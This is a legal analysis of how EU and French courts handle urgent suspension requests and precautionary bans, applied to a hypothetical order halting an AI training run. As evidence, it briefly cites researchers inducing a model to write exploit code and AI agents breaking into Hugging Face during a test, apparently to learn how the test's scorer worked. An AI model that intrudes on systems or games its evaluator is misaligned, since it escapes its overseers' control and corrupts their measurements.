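For a developer under the model order, the refusal to suspend on 30 March matters more than the judgment of 27 July. Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the court suspend an EU measure if the circumstances require it, and Article 279 lets it order any other interim measure it considers necessary. Judges presume that EU measures are lawful and suspend them only exceptionally. The president of the General Court usually decides these applications alone, often without an oral hearing, and the losing party can appeal to the Court of Justice.

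The applicant needs a prima facie case, which means at least one argument that does not look unfounded at first sight. This is a fairly low bar, and a difficult legal question meets it if it needs a fuller examination than the judge can give in urgent proceedings. Whether Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to stop a training run is probably such a question.

The applicant must also show urgency, meaning that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court decides the main case. Many applications fail on this condition. Finally, the judge weighs the applicant's interest in a suspension against the public interest in applying the measure immediately. The judge can consider these conditions in any order and refuse the suspension as soon as one is not met.

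In September 2026 even a member state, Poland, failed to show urgency when it sought to suspend the provisional application of the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. Poland said the agreement would harm farmers and public health, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026) reports that the judge found no concrete evidence that such harm was likely or imminent. Poland had not provided specific financial information to show that competition would force farmers out of business. It also argued that the EU had acted unlawfully, but the judge held that illegality is not in itself irreparable harm. A developer with an excellent legal case against a halt could therefore still have to obey it.

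Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable because a court can order someone to repay it later. The General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023) sets out the main exceptions. For example, a judge may suspend a measure if the loss would threaten the company's survival before the final judgment. The judge considers the whole corporate group's resources, so a subsidiary with a wealthy parent can rarely rely on its own lack of funds.

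A judge may also suspend an order to protect a company's market position. The company has to show that it would lose a market share that is large relative to the size of its group, and that structural or legal obstacles would prevent it from winning back a significant part of that share. Showing that customers might prefer a competitor for a while is not enough.

Harm can also be irreparable if nobody can measure it. Judges have accepted this mainly when a company would have to publish business secrets, because it could never find out who had read them or what those readers had gained. But the Court of Justice confirmed in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024) that a company's loss is not irreparable just because the company might not win damages later.

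This last rule is hard on applicants. Judges refuse suspensions because companies can claim damages, but a company cannot obtain damages from the EU merely by showing that a measure was unlawful. It could lose money during a halt, win the main case and still receive nothing. The Court of Justice has answered that urgent proceedings exist to keep the final judgment effective and cannot replace a claim for damages. That makes sense when the measure will still be in force at judgment, but it is less convincing for a 90-day order, because the judgment would come too late to restore any training time.

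### Amazon's suspension and its reversal

Amazon's case shows that a technology company can win a suspension but can also easily lose it. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online store as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries. The designation required Amazon to offer customers recommendations that did not rely on profiling and to publish a searchable archive of advertisements on its site. On 6 July Amazon asked the General Court to suspend both duties.

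Amazon estimated that the change to its recommendations would cost it between $500 million and $3.8 billion. The president of the General Court replied that the loss could therefore be quantified, so Amazon could claim damages if it won. Amazon had not said that the loss would threaten its survival. He also thought the harm was uncertain, because customers would choose whether to turn off personalised recommendations, and Amazon could explain to them the disadvantages of doing so.

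Amazon had more success with the archive, which would show how long each advertising campaign ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. If the court annulled the duty to publish the archive after publication, competitors would already have the information. On 27 September 2023 the president suspended that duty, but Amazon still had to compile the archive so that it could be published if Amazon lost.

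The Commission appealed, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension on 27 March 2024 because the first judge had relied on additional arguments from Amazon without letting the Commission answer them. The vice-president then considered the application himself. He agreed that Amazon had a serious legal argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm from publishing its secrets, but found that the public interest outweighed Amazon's interests.

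He reasoned that advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue and that the company had not shown that the archive threatened its existence or long-term development. If Amazon won the main case, it could stop publishing the archive and develop new advertising strategies in private. A suspension might delay protections for users by several years and would give Amazon an advantage over other large platforms that had to obey the same rules.

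Amazon had meanwhile obtained a provisional suspension. Article 157(2) of the General Court's rules of procedure allows the president to suspend a measure before the other side has replied, to give time to consider the application properly. The court used this power on 28 July 2023, 22 days after Amazon applied, although the Commission had by then submitted its observations. The vice-president of the Court of Justice later stressed that such an order is only a stopgap and that the judge must hear both sides before deciding the application.

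The provisional suspension and the one that followed it together lasted 243 days. If a developer obtained the same protection from the model order, the 90 days would pass without any halt, and losing on appeal would matter little to the developer.

### ByteDance, Broadcom and Google

In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms. ByteDance applied to suspend the designation on 20 November, calling the potential harm "existential". It said it would have to reveal how it profiled users, and that limits on combining their data would prevent it from entering a new market before established companies dominated that market.

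In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the General Court rejected ByteDance's application for interim measures on 9 February for lack of urgency. On the first argument, the court's president pointed out that ByteDance had to publish only an overview of its profiling methods and could leave out business secrets. ByteDance had also not explained what its confidential information was or how much it was worth to competitors. But the court agreed to expedite the main case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures*.

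Beaver (2026) reported on 4 August that an EU court had refused to suspend an order requiring the American chipmaker Broadcom to hand over documents for a competition investigation. Broadcom argued that legal privilege outside the EU protected some of the documents, but the court found that it had not established even a prima facie case that this prevented the Commission from demanding them.

Google's application for a suspension concerns AI more directly. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules on how Google must share its search data with competitors under the DMA, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*. CNA reported on 30 September that Google had challenged the decision in the General Court and asked the court to suspend it. OpenAI is among the companies that stand to benefit from the rules, since the Commission wants AI chatbots to be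 able to compete with Google Search. The court does not appear to have ruled on the suspension by October 2026.

A Google spokesperson told CNA that the order risked serious harm to the privacy of European users. That argument may help Google when the judge weighs the competing interests, but it will not by itself show urgency, because an applicant must prove harm to itself. The Commission can also point to its restrictions on the data. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings sharing Google search data*, recipients may use the data to improve their search services but not to train general-purpose AI models.

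The table shows how long these applicants waited and how much a developer would lose over the same period, at €3 million a day, if it applied on the first day of the model order.

| Applicant | Application | Decision | Days | Result | Developer's loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT France | 8 March 2022 | 30 March 2022 | 22 | Refused | €66 million |
| Amazon, provisional | 6 July 2023 | 28 July 2023 | 22 | Suspended | €66 million |
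| Amazon, after full consideration | 6 July 2023 | 27 September 2023 | 83 | Partly suspended, reversed in March 2024 | €249 million |
| ByteDance | 20 November 2023 | 9 February 2024 | 81 | Refused | €243 million |
| Broadcom | — | Reported 4 August 2026 | — | Refused | — |
| Poland | 10 May 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 142 | Refused | €270 million |
| Google | September 2026 | Pending | — | — | — |

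The court may have been able to move faster in the cases with longer waits. ByteDance did not have to comply with its new duties until 6 March 2024, and the president decided a month earlier. Amazon asked for a provisional suspension if the court could not decide by 1 August 2023, and received one four days before that date. RT France is the better guide for a developer, because the ban was already in force when the company applied. The developer should also ask for a provisional suspension, since a 22-day wait would take up nearly a quarter of the model order's duration.

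### The Commission's emergency order against Meta

The Commission itself relied on irreparable harm when it ordered Meta to give competing AI assistants access to WhatsApp. According to Mondaq, Meta announced in October 2025 that it would exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, leaving only Meta AI. In March 2026 it let them back in for a fee, which the Commission thought had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, while it continued to investigate whether Meta was abusing a dominant position.

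The Commission can impose such interim measures under EU competition law if it finds a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has rarely used this power. In this case it argued that the market for AI assistants was still forming and that Meta could gain a lead that no later decision would fully reverse. In the published decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that its competitors did not need WhatsApp. Meta may have to maintain the access for up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

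Meta said it would challenge the order in the General Court, but it is unclear whether Meta also applied for a suspension. The case of IMS Health, a data company that faced a similar Commission order in 2001, would be a useful precedent. The court suspended that order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm to competition irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order.

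IMS Health shows that EU judges will suspend even an emergency measure if its legal basis looks weak. But in that case the Commission was protecting competition, and its opponent could argue that competition would recover. A judge would be more reluctant to suspend an order if the Commission feared that an AI model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Would a judge suspend the model order?

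The €270 million loss is serious, but a judge would probably not consider it irreparable. The developer has worked out the cost to the day, and this precision would hurt its application, as Amazon's estimate did. The developer would need to show that the loss would destroy the company, or that it would suffer some other harm that money could not repair.

Suppose the developer has €150 million in cash, no other income and no wealthy parent company. It would run out of money after 50 days, and detailed accounts might persuade a judge that the case was urgent. If a large technology company owned the developer, this argument would almost certainly fail. If that company held only a minority stake, the outcome would be harder to predict. The Commission would say that the investor could cover the loss, and the developer would reply that the investor did not have to and might refuse.

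Losing a lead over competitors could cost the developer more than the idle computing time. A competitor that released its model three months before the developer might sign up customers the developer could have won. If customers can change models easily, a good later release could still win many of them. The developer would therefore have to show that they would be unable to switch, for instance because they had signed exclusive contracts for several years. In the Amazon appeal, an expert suggested that sellers who left might get used to another platform, but the judge wanted evidence that this was likely.

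The developer could cite the Commission's decision against Meta. If three months of exclusion can permanently weaken an AI assistant, the Commission would find it awkward to argue that three months without training do no lasting damage. But Meta's competitors faced an exclusion with no end date and depended on access to one very large platform. The model order would end after 90 days and would let the developer keep selling its existing models. The decision would help most if the developer could show that a particular opportunity, such as a contract to supply the default assistant on millions of phones, would arise during the halt and not again for years.

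The developer might also argue that nobody could calculate the value of the lead it had lost. That is probably true, but Amazon lost with a similar argument about its recommendations. The argument succeeded only against the disclosure of secrets, so if the authority wanted to publish the developer's training methods as well as suspend the run, the developer would have a much better chance of stopping the publication than the suspension.

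If the developer proved irreparable harm, the judge would still have to weigh the interests on both sides. The judge normally asks which decision the final judgment could reverse. Amazon lost partly because an annulment would still have helped it by letting it stop publishing new information. The developer can argue that its position is worse, because no judgment could give back the 90 days. The authority would reply that it can let a training run resume but cannot undo a cyberattack. If the authority has credible evidence of such a danger, most judges would probably rather risk a wrongful delay.

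A judge can also suspend only part of an order. The judge in the Amazon case separated compiling the archive from publishing it, and a judge considering the model order could let training continue while forbidding the developer to release the result. A developer that asks for this has a better chance than one that asks the judge to suspend the whole order, unless the authority fears harm before release.

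### When a national court has to decide

If a national authority carries out a halt that the Commission ordered, an affected company might ask a national court to suspend the national measure. The court can do so temporarily, even if the company's real objection is to the EU measure behind it. The Court of Justice set the conditions in *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen* (1991), a dispute about a levy on German sugar producers.

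The national judge must have serious doubts about the validity of the EU measure and must refer the question to the Court of Justice, unless that court is already considering it. The applicant must face serious and irreparable damage, and purely financial damage does not normally qualify. The judge must also consider the EU's interest in applying its law, including whether the measure would become useless without immediate effect. If a suspension would put EU funds at risk, the judge must consider whether the applicant should provide security.

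In *Atlanta* (1995), banana importers asked a German court to grant them additional import licences, not just a suspension, while the courts considered whether the EU's rules on bananas were valid. The Court of Justice held that national judges could grant such positive measures under much the same conditions as a suspension. The judges must explain why they think the EU measure may be invalid and respect what the EU courts have already decided about it. They should also consider what would happen if many other national courts did the same.

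A developer therefore gains little by choosing a national court over Luxembourg, because the test is almost the same. Under *TWD*, a developer that received the order directly from the Commission would have to sue in Luxembourg anyway. *Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta* would be more useful to a cloud company or business customer that could not sue there directly.

These conditions apply only if the company disputes the validity of the EU measure behind the national one. If it accepts that the AI Act or the GDPR is valid but says that a national authority applied it wrongly, the national court uses its own rules on interim relief. Those rules must not make it practically impossible to protect EU rights or be less favourable than the rules for similar domestic claims. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Unibet* (2007), a case about a British betting company's advertising in Sweden. A developer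 could therefore face different tests in Berlin, Paris and Rome over similar orders, and some of those courts might give more weight to financial loss than the judges in Luxembourg do.

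## Pfizer and bans imposed under scientific uncertainty

A developer that cannot get a halt order suspended can still try to have it annulled. The authority would then have to justify acting against an unproven danger. In EU law it can rely on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. The leading case on how much evidence they need is Pfizer, which concerned an antibiotic in animal feed.

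### The ban on virginiamycin

For over thirty years, farmers gave animals such as pigs and poultry small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin, which made them grow faster on less food. Pfizer was the world's only producer. Doctors did not prescribe virginiamycin, but it belonged to the same family as pristinamycin and Synercid, two human medicines that might become a last resort against hospital infections resistant to other drugs. Bacteria in animals could become resistant to virginiamycin, and if that resistance spread to bacteria in people, the human medicines might stop working. According to the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), known in English as *Pfizer v Council*, both sides accepted that nobody had proved this.

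Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 on the basis of a report by its state veterinary laboratory, although the laboratory saw no serious risk as long as Danish doctors did not use these medicines. The Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which largely agreed with Pfizer. In July the committee found no new evidence that resistance passed from animals to people and no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It said a full assessment would require figures on how much resistance came from livestock, and it was confident that no danger would arise before scientists had completed one. Denmark also submitted a new experiment on the transfer of a resistance gene between bacteria in the guts of live rats, but the committee answered in one sentence that this added nothing new.

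On 17 December 1998 the Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed throughout the EU. It left four more on the market, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Countries without their own ban could allow virginiamycin until 30 June 1999, and the Commission had to reconsider the ban by the end of 2000 in light of new research.

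Pfizer sued in January 1999 and applied for a suspension four weeks later. The president of the Court of First instance, now the General Court, refused it 135 days after the application, on the last day of the transition period. The Court of First Instance (1999) explained that Pfizer could still sell the product outside the EU and had not shown that its Belgian factory would close. The president also held that public health had to take precedence over economic interests. In November, Pfizer lost its appeal against the refusal. On 11 September 2002, more than three and a half years after Pfizer sued, the Court of First Instance dismissed the main case and ordered the company to pay the Council's costs.

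### What the authority has to show

Pfizer argued that the EU institutions should have proved that the risk was real and serious. The court disagreed, because an authority that has to wait for proof may have to wait until the harm has happened. But it held that a ban cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). There must be some probability of harm, and the available scientific data must support it. An authority may not demand zero risk, a standard no product could meet.

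In Pfizer, the EU institutions had to show that they had assessed the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed and had an objective scientific basis for concluding that it existed. Independent experts must carry out the scientific part of the assessment. If there is too little data for a full assessment, a public authority can still act, even at very short notice. The authority also decides how much risk society should accept, and it can be stricter if the damage would be severe or hard to reverse.

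Pfizer objected that Danish doctors were treating the infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace the old ones, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court replied that resistance was appearing worldwide and was practically irreversible once it had developed. Medicine benefits from having several antibiotics available. The Council could legitimately protect the patients who needed them most, and even medicines that doctors still rarely used.

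The Council was also free to depart from the committee's opinion, but it had to give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". It did so partly by using the committee's analysis, along with the rat study and reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization. The committee's one-sentence reply about the rat study contained no reasoning, so the court did not regard it as a scientific opinion. The Commission should normally have asked for a proper one, but the court excused the omission because the institutions could already judge the study from the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments.

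On the same day, the Court of First Instance was even more lenient towards the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it upheld the ban based on research on related antibiotics, although the committee had never given an opinion on bacitracin zinc itself. An authority could cite this ruling to justify halting a training run on the grounds that similar models had proved dangerous. However, the court stressed that authorities may skip the expert committee only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

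### Why a deferential court still checks the evidence

In such cases, the court annuls a measure only if the authority made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. Judges are poorly placed to settle a dispute between microbiologists, and the treaties give the decision to the political institutions. The court reasoned similarly about the committee, whose members had scientific expertise but no democratic mandate to decide which risks the public should bear.

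If judges will not decide whether the authority was right, a company's protection depends heavily on the procedure. The Court of First Instance said that procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority may seriously harm a business on incomplete knowledge. The authority must examine all relevant evidence carefully and impartially. Judges can check, without being scientists, whether it consulted qualified people, answered their objections and considered studies that contradicted its view.

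The court took this duty from *Technische Universität München* (1991), in which a university sought to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission refused after consulting a group of experts. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the group lacked the necessary technical knowledge and the university had been unable to put its case. The judges did not need to decide for themselves how the microscope compared with European ones.

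Review for manifest error can also be demanding. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a Commission decision blocking a merger between two packaging companies. The Commission had predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for plastic bottling equipment. The Court said that judges must check whether evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. A prediction that depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect needs particularly convincing evidence. The precautionary principle played no part in the case, but a developer could use the same argument against a forecast of what its model will do.

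A halt order addressed to one developer is an individual decision, so the authority would also have to hear the developer first, unless the urgency exception from the RT France case applied. Pfizer and Alpharma had no right to a hearing because their products fell under a general regulation, and the EU does not have to hear companies before it adopts general legislation.

### Neonicotinoids and the cost of a ban

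The EU courts later applied the same approach to pesticides. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, a type of insecticide, because of the risk to bees. Farmers could no longer use them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, but still could on crops such as sugar beet, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018) recounts that Bayer and Syngenta sued in August 2013. They lost in the General Court in 2018. Bayer appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Case C‑499/18 P* (2021), nearly eight years after the restrictions.

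Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for new guidelines on testing pesticides for harm to bees. The courts held that the Commission could act on the knowledge it had. A Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. The courts would probably also reject a developer's argument that an authority should wait for an agreed method of testing AI models.

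That was an exaggeration. The General Court dismissed Bayer's case in 2018, but on the same day it annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in *BASF Agro v Commission*. The Commission's own guidelines on the precautionary principle require it to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and it had not done so for fipronil. In the Bayer case the court accepted a fairly informal examination, without exact figures or a separate report. The authority behind the model order could probably satisfy this requirement with a few pages comparing the developer's €270 million loss and the effects on its customers with the harm the authority feared. If the file contained nothing about costs, the developer could win without disputing the science.

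### Artegodan and the need for something new

In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), eleven weeks after *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance found that the evidence did not support a precautionary measure. In 1996 the Commission had reviewed a group of appetite suppressants and let them stay on the market under stricter conditions. In 2000 it ordered the member states to withdraw their authorisations. Its experts had no important new data on the medicines but now thought that a slimming drug was effective only if it produced lasting weight loss.

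The court annulled the withdrawals mainly because the Commission had no power to order them, but added that they would have been unlawful even if it had had that power. The authority needed solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubts about a medicine's safety or effectiveness, though it did not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. A new consensus on how to judge the old data was not enough. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 on the question of power alone, so the reasoning about evidence carries less weight. Artegodan later failed to obtain damages.

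An authority that approves a developer's safety tests in January and halts the model in June on the same results should expect the developer to cite *Artegodan*. It would have a stronger case if it could point to a new incident or a new way around the safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, because the medicines had authorisations that authorities could legally withdraw only on certain grounds, while nobody in the EU needs an authorisation to train a model. Bayer's spokesperson also read the 2021 ruling as allowing the Commission to review a pesticide's approval without new scientific data, though reviewing an approval is different from withdrawing it.

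*Artegodan* also helps authorities because the court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment. This makes the principle easier to apply to an AI model that might help people attack computer systems, a danger very different from those posed by antibiotics and pesticides.

### Hornbeck and the second moratorium

A developer might gain little by winning on the quality of the authority's reasons, as an American case shows. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven workers and started a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, challenged the moratorium together with other businesses. In *Hornbeck v Salazar*, Judge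 Martin Feldman blocked it on 22 June, 15 days after they sued.

Oil was still flowing into the sea, so the danger was not hypothetical. But Feldman thought the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others, regardless of their equipment or safety record. Its report also implied that the engineers who had reviewed it supported the moratorium, but several of them publicly said they did not. After *Alpharma*, a European court might have been more tolerant of the blanket approach. But it would probably have objected just as strongly to the misleading account of the expert advice, because the duty to examine evidence impartially would mean little if an authority could misstate that evidence.

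On 12 July the department issued a second moratorium, which lasted until October. It defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of water depth, and gave fuller reasons and more evidence. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his injunction, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the injunction covered only the first moratorium.

EU law also generally lets an authority replace an annulled measure with one that corrects the mistake. If the developer under the model order won as quickly as Hornbeck did, and a new order followed 20 days later as it did there, the developer could train in the meantime and avoid €60 million of the loss. But the new order could restart the 90 days. The developer would do better with an argument that fuller reasons cannot fix, such as that the authority lacked the power to issue the order.

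### Would evidence about AI be enough?

The authority would probably have several kinds of evidence, and a court should not treat them alike. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, resemble the rat study. They can demonstrate a danger under artificial conditions without showing how often it would occur in practice. The researchers who got Anthropic's Fable 5 to write exploit code in June 2026 showed that the model could write it, but not that anyone would use it in an attack. The court in *Pfizer* accepted evidence with a similar gap.

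Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. This would be a serious argument against a European halt, because stopping one of several equally capable models may achieve little. The Council also left some antibiotics on the market, but it could explain why it treated them differently: doctors used the banned ones or close relatives of them. An authority that halts a model should be able to explain just as clearly how that model differs from those it leaves available.

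Incident reports show that harm can occur outside a laboratory, but early reports may be wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the first account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Perez notes that later reports replaced this account and found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked. An authority that relied on the first account in July would not have made a manifest error, because courts review a decision against the evidence that was or should have been available when it was made. If the authority repeated that account when renewing an order in September, the developer would have good grounds for a challenge.

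Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213, of which about 80% involved no stop. This supports his argument for better ways to stop AI, but it does not show how likely a particular training run is to cause harm, because the data leave out the systems that harmed nobody.

Forecasts are the weakest evidence if they stand alone. Disagreement among experts does not make a forecast worthless, and the scientists in *Pfizer* disagreed too, but about one biological process that they could test in animals. A forecast that a model will help cause a catastrophe may depend on the model's future abilities, its users' intentions and the state of other people's defences. The court in *Tetra Laval* was worried about this kind of chain of cause and effect.

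Developers' own warnings would be awkward for them in court. Perez cites a statement of July 2026 in which 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. But someone could support this and still believe a particular run is safe. An internal test report on the halted model would be much more damaging, because the developer could hardly call a danger hypothetical when its own staff had measured it.

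Together, this evidence could be stronger than what the Council had in 1998, because the attack on Hugging Face actually happened, while the danger from virginiamycin was unproven. If the latest saved version of the halted model showed similar abilities, the authority would have experimental evidence about that model as well as a real incident involving comparable models. It could add that the harm might be as irreversible as antibiotic resistance, and that a 90-day pause is milder than the ban Pfizer faced. Under *Pfizer*, the authority does not have to quantify the probability of harm.

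The developer's best reply is that most of this evidence concerns other models. Virginiamycin had been in use for decades, and scientists had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from farm animals and from hospital patients in France. A partly trained model is new, so the authority has to infer what it will be able to do when training ends, then assume that someone will misuse it or that it will escape control, and that existing defences will fail. The Hugging Face attack also happened in a test with reduced safeguards. Many expert bodies had recommended ending the use of antibiotics to promote growth, while general calls to slow AI development do not specify which training runs should stop. On this view, the order would rest on the sort of conjecture that *Pfizer* prohibits.

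This reply should succeed against an order based only on general warnings and forecasts. It would probably fail if the authority had tested a saved version of the model, or a very similar predecessor, and independent experts had explained in writing why the results were worrying. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel that could give such an explanation, and the Commission could depart from the panel's advice if it gave equally rigorous reasons. A developer that refused to let officials test its model could not easily complain that their assessment was incomplete.

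The developer could still point out that Article 93 of the AI Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can order measures to reduce a systemic risk. The precautionary principle can help the Commission argue that the evaluation's results were serious enough to justify such measures, but it cannot replace an evaluation that the Commission never carried out.

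## The TikTok block in New Caledonia

The Commission can act only where EU law gives it a power. In an emergency, a national government may claim powers that no statute gives it, as France did in May 2024 when its prime minister, Gabriel Attal, blocked TikTok throughout New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific. *Blocco di TikTok in Nuova Caledonia* (Corte costituzionale, 2024), a note by the research service of Italy's constitutional court, calls the block unprecedented in Europe.

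Riots broke out on 13 May over a constitutional amendment that would have let more of the territory's newer residents vote in its elections. Attal ordered the block on 14 May. The block and a state of emergency took effect the next day, and he lifted the block on 29 May. Fourteen people died in the unrest, according to Journal du Net's *L'Etat sanctionné pour avoir suspendu TikTok pendant les émeutes calédoniennes*.

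### Six days to a refusal

On 17 May the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, the human-rights association Ligue des droits de l'homme and three individuals asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. They used the référé-liberté, an urgent procedure for protecting fundamental freedoms. The applicant must show that the case is urgent and that a public authority has infringed such a freedom in a serious and manifestly unlawful way. The judge can then order any measure needed to protect the freedom, and the law requires a ruling within 48 hours.

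The judge took longer than that, holding a hearing on 21 May and accepting written arguments until noon the next day. On 23 May the Conseil d'État (2024) refused to suspend the block. Six days is still quick compared with the 22 days RT France waited in Luxembourg. A developer under the model order would lose €18 million in six days and €66 million in 22.

The applicants lost because they failed to show urgency. They argued that such a serious infringement was urgent in itself, but the judge held that applicants must show why they need the court to act within days, and that the judge must weigh this need against the public interest in keeping the measure in force. These applicants had offered no evidence of a particular need. The block affected one social network, and other networks, the press, television and radio remained available. The government had also promised to lift the block as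 soon as the disorder ended, and said that the block had already helped to calm the situation. Having found no urgency, the judge did not decide whether the block was lawful.

TikTok could have produced figures for its own losses, but it was not among the applicants. A developer ordered to halt could produce such figures from the first day. But the judge might reply that the order stops one training run and does not affect the company's other models. The judge would still consider what could happen if the run continued.

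La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* complains that TikTok stayed blocked for more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended.

### Worship, cinemas and a different urgent application

Applicants do sometimes win a référé-liberté against an emergency measure. During the second Covid-19 lockdown, a French government decree of 27 November 2020 let religious services resume but limited them to 30 people, whatever the size of the building. Two days later the urgent-applications judge found the limit disproportionate and manifestly unlawful and gave the prime minister three days to change it. No other permitted activity had a fixed limit that ignored the size of the premises. Shops, for example, could admit one customer for every eight square metres. The government replaced the limit with a rule about leaving seats and rows empty.

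Cinemas and theatres, however, lost their challenge. They had been closed since 30 October and hoped to reopen on 15 December, but the government kept them shut. On 23 December the judge accepted that the closure seriously infringed several freedoms, including artistic expression and the freedom to run a business, and that venues with good precautions were safer than some other indoor gatherings. The judge also accepted that a lingering risk of infection could not by itself justify a general closure. But because the virus was spreading so widely that it might soon overwhelm hospitals, and a new variant had appeared in Britain, the judge held that the closure was not manifestly unlawful. The venues stayed shut until May 2021.

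The judge didn't need to know any epidemiology to see that 30 people was an odd limit for a cathedral, but reopening the cinemas would have required overruling the government's forecast about hospitals. Most challenges to an AI halt would be more like the cinema case, because they would depend on a disputed forecast. A developer would have a better chance if the order had an obvious flaw. For example, an authority worried about cyberattacks might halt every training run above a certain size, including one for a weather model.

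The developer could also use another urgent procedure, the référé-suspension, alongside an action for annulment. The developer would need to raise only a serious doubt about the order's legality, but the judge would not have to rule within 48 hours. In *Confédération nationale des radios libres* (2001), the Conseil d'État held that purely financial harm can make such an application urgent, even if compensation could later repair it. This test is much more favourable to a developer than the irreparable-harm test in Luxembourg. La Quadrature du Net thought a référé-suspension would be too slow to help against the TikTok block, but a ruling after three or four weeks would still be useful against a 90-day order.

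### Acting without a statute

The actions for annulment continued after TikTok returned, and the Conseil d'État (2025) decided them on 1 April 2025. It first had to establish where Attal's power came from. The government relied on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances rather than on France's 1955 law on states of emergency, which lets the interior minister cut off online services that incite or glorify terrorism. The Conseil d'État had developed the doctrine during the First World War, accepting in *Heyriès* (1918) that wartime conditions had allowed the president to suspend a law protecting civil servants in disciplinary cases. Marie Laur writes in *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the doctrine returned in the Second World War and then fell into disuse.

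The doctrine covers events serious enough to disrupt the work of public authorities, immediately endanger people's health or their access to essential services, or threaten public order. An authority may then go beyond its normal powers if it cannot act under the existing rules and the measure is indispensable. The administrative courts review such measures fully, whereas the EU courts in cases like *Pfizer* look only for manifest errors.

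The applicants objected that Parliament had already limited the government's emergency power to block online services to cases of terrorism. The court replied that the government can still rely on exceptional circumstances during a state of emergency if neither its emergency powers nor ordinary law can meet the need. It also rejected an argument based on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that restrictions on free expression be prescribed by law. The doctrine comes from case law rather than statute, but the court considered that case law well established and therefore foreseeable enough.

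Laur doubts that people could foresee the use of a doctrine that had hardly appeared since 1945. She also objects that a government can now enlarge its own powers after Parliament has defined them, with only the administrative courts to restrain it. This objection is strong because Parliament had considered this type of measure. The best answer is that no legislature can foresee every emergency, and that answer would be stronger for a new danger from AI than for a riot. The European Court of Human Rights might still disagree with the French court, although Laur notes that the European court has been lenient towards France in emergency cases.

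### Which conditions the government failed

The court held that a government may completely block an online service without statutory authority only if the block is indispensable and the government cannot immediately use a less restrictive technical measure. The block may last only as long as it takes to find such a measure and put it in place.

Attal met some of these conditions. The riots were serious enough, and TikTok's algorithms were spreading calls for violence very quickly. The court also accepted that nothing milder was immediately available, so he was entitled to block the service at first. But he set the block to last as long as the disorder did, and did not provide for it to end sooner if a milder measure became possible, such as disabling some of TikTok's features. The court found this disproportionate and annulled the decision.

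In May 2024 the government's promise to lift the block when the disorder ended helped persuade the urgent-applications judge that the measure was temporary. In April 2025 the court annulled the block, largely because its length depended on the disorder. The rulings do not conflict, since the first concerned only urgency. But tying the block to the disorder helped the government while the block was in force, and counted against it only ten months after TikTok had returned.

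Albania's TikTok ban ended similarly. The country suspended the service for eleven months from early 2025, after a 14-year-old died in a fight that followed an argument on social media. Boursorama's *Mobilisations sociales, violences* reports that the following March, the constitutional court found that the ban had violated free expression.

### What the claimants won and what the government learned

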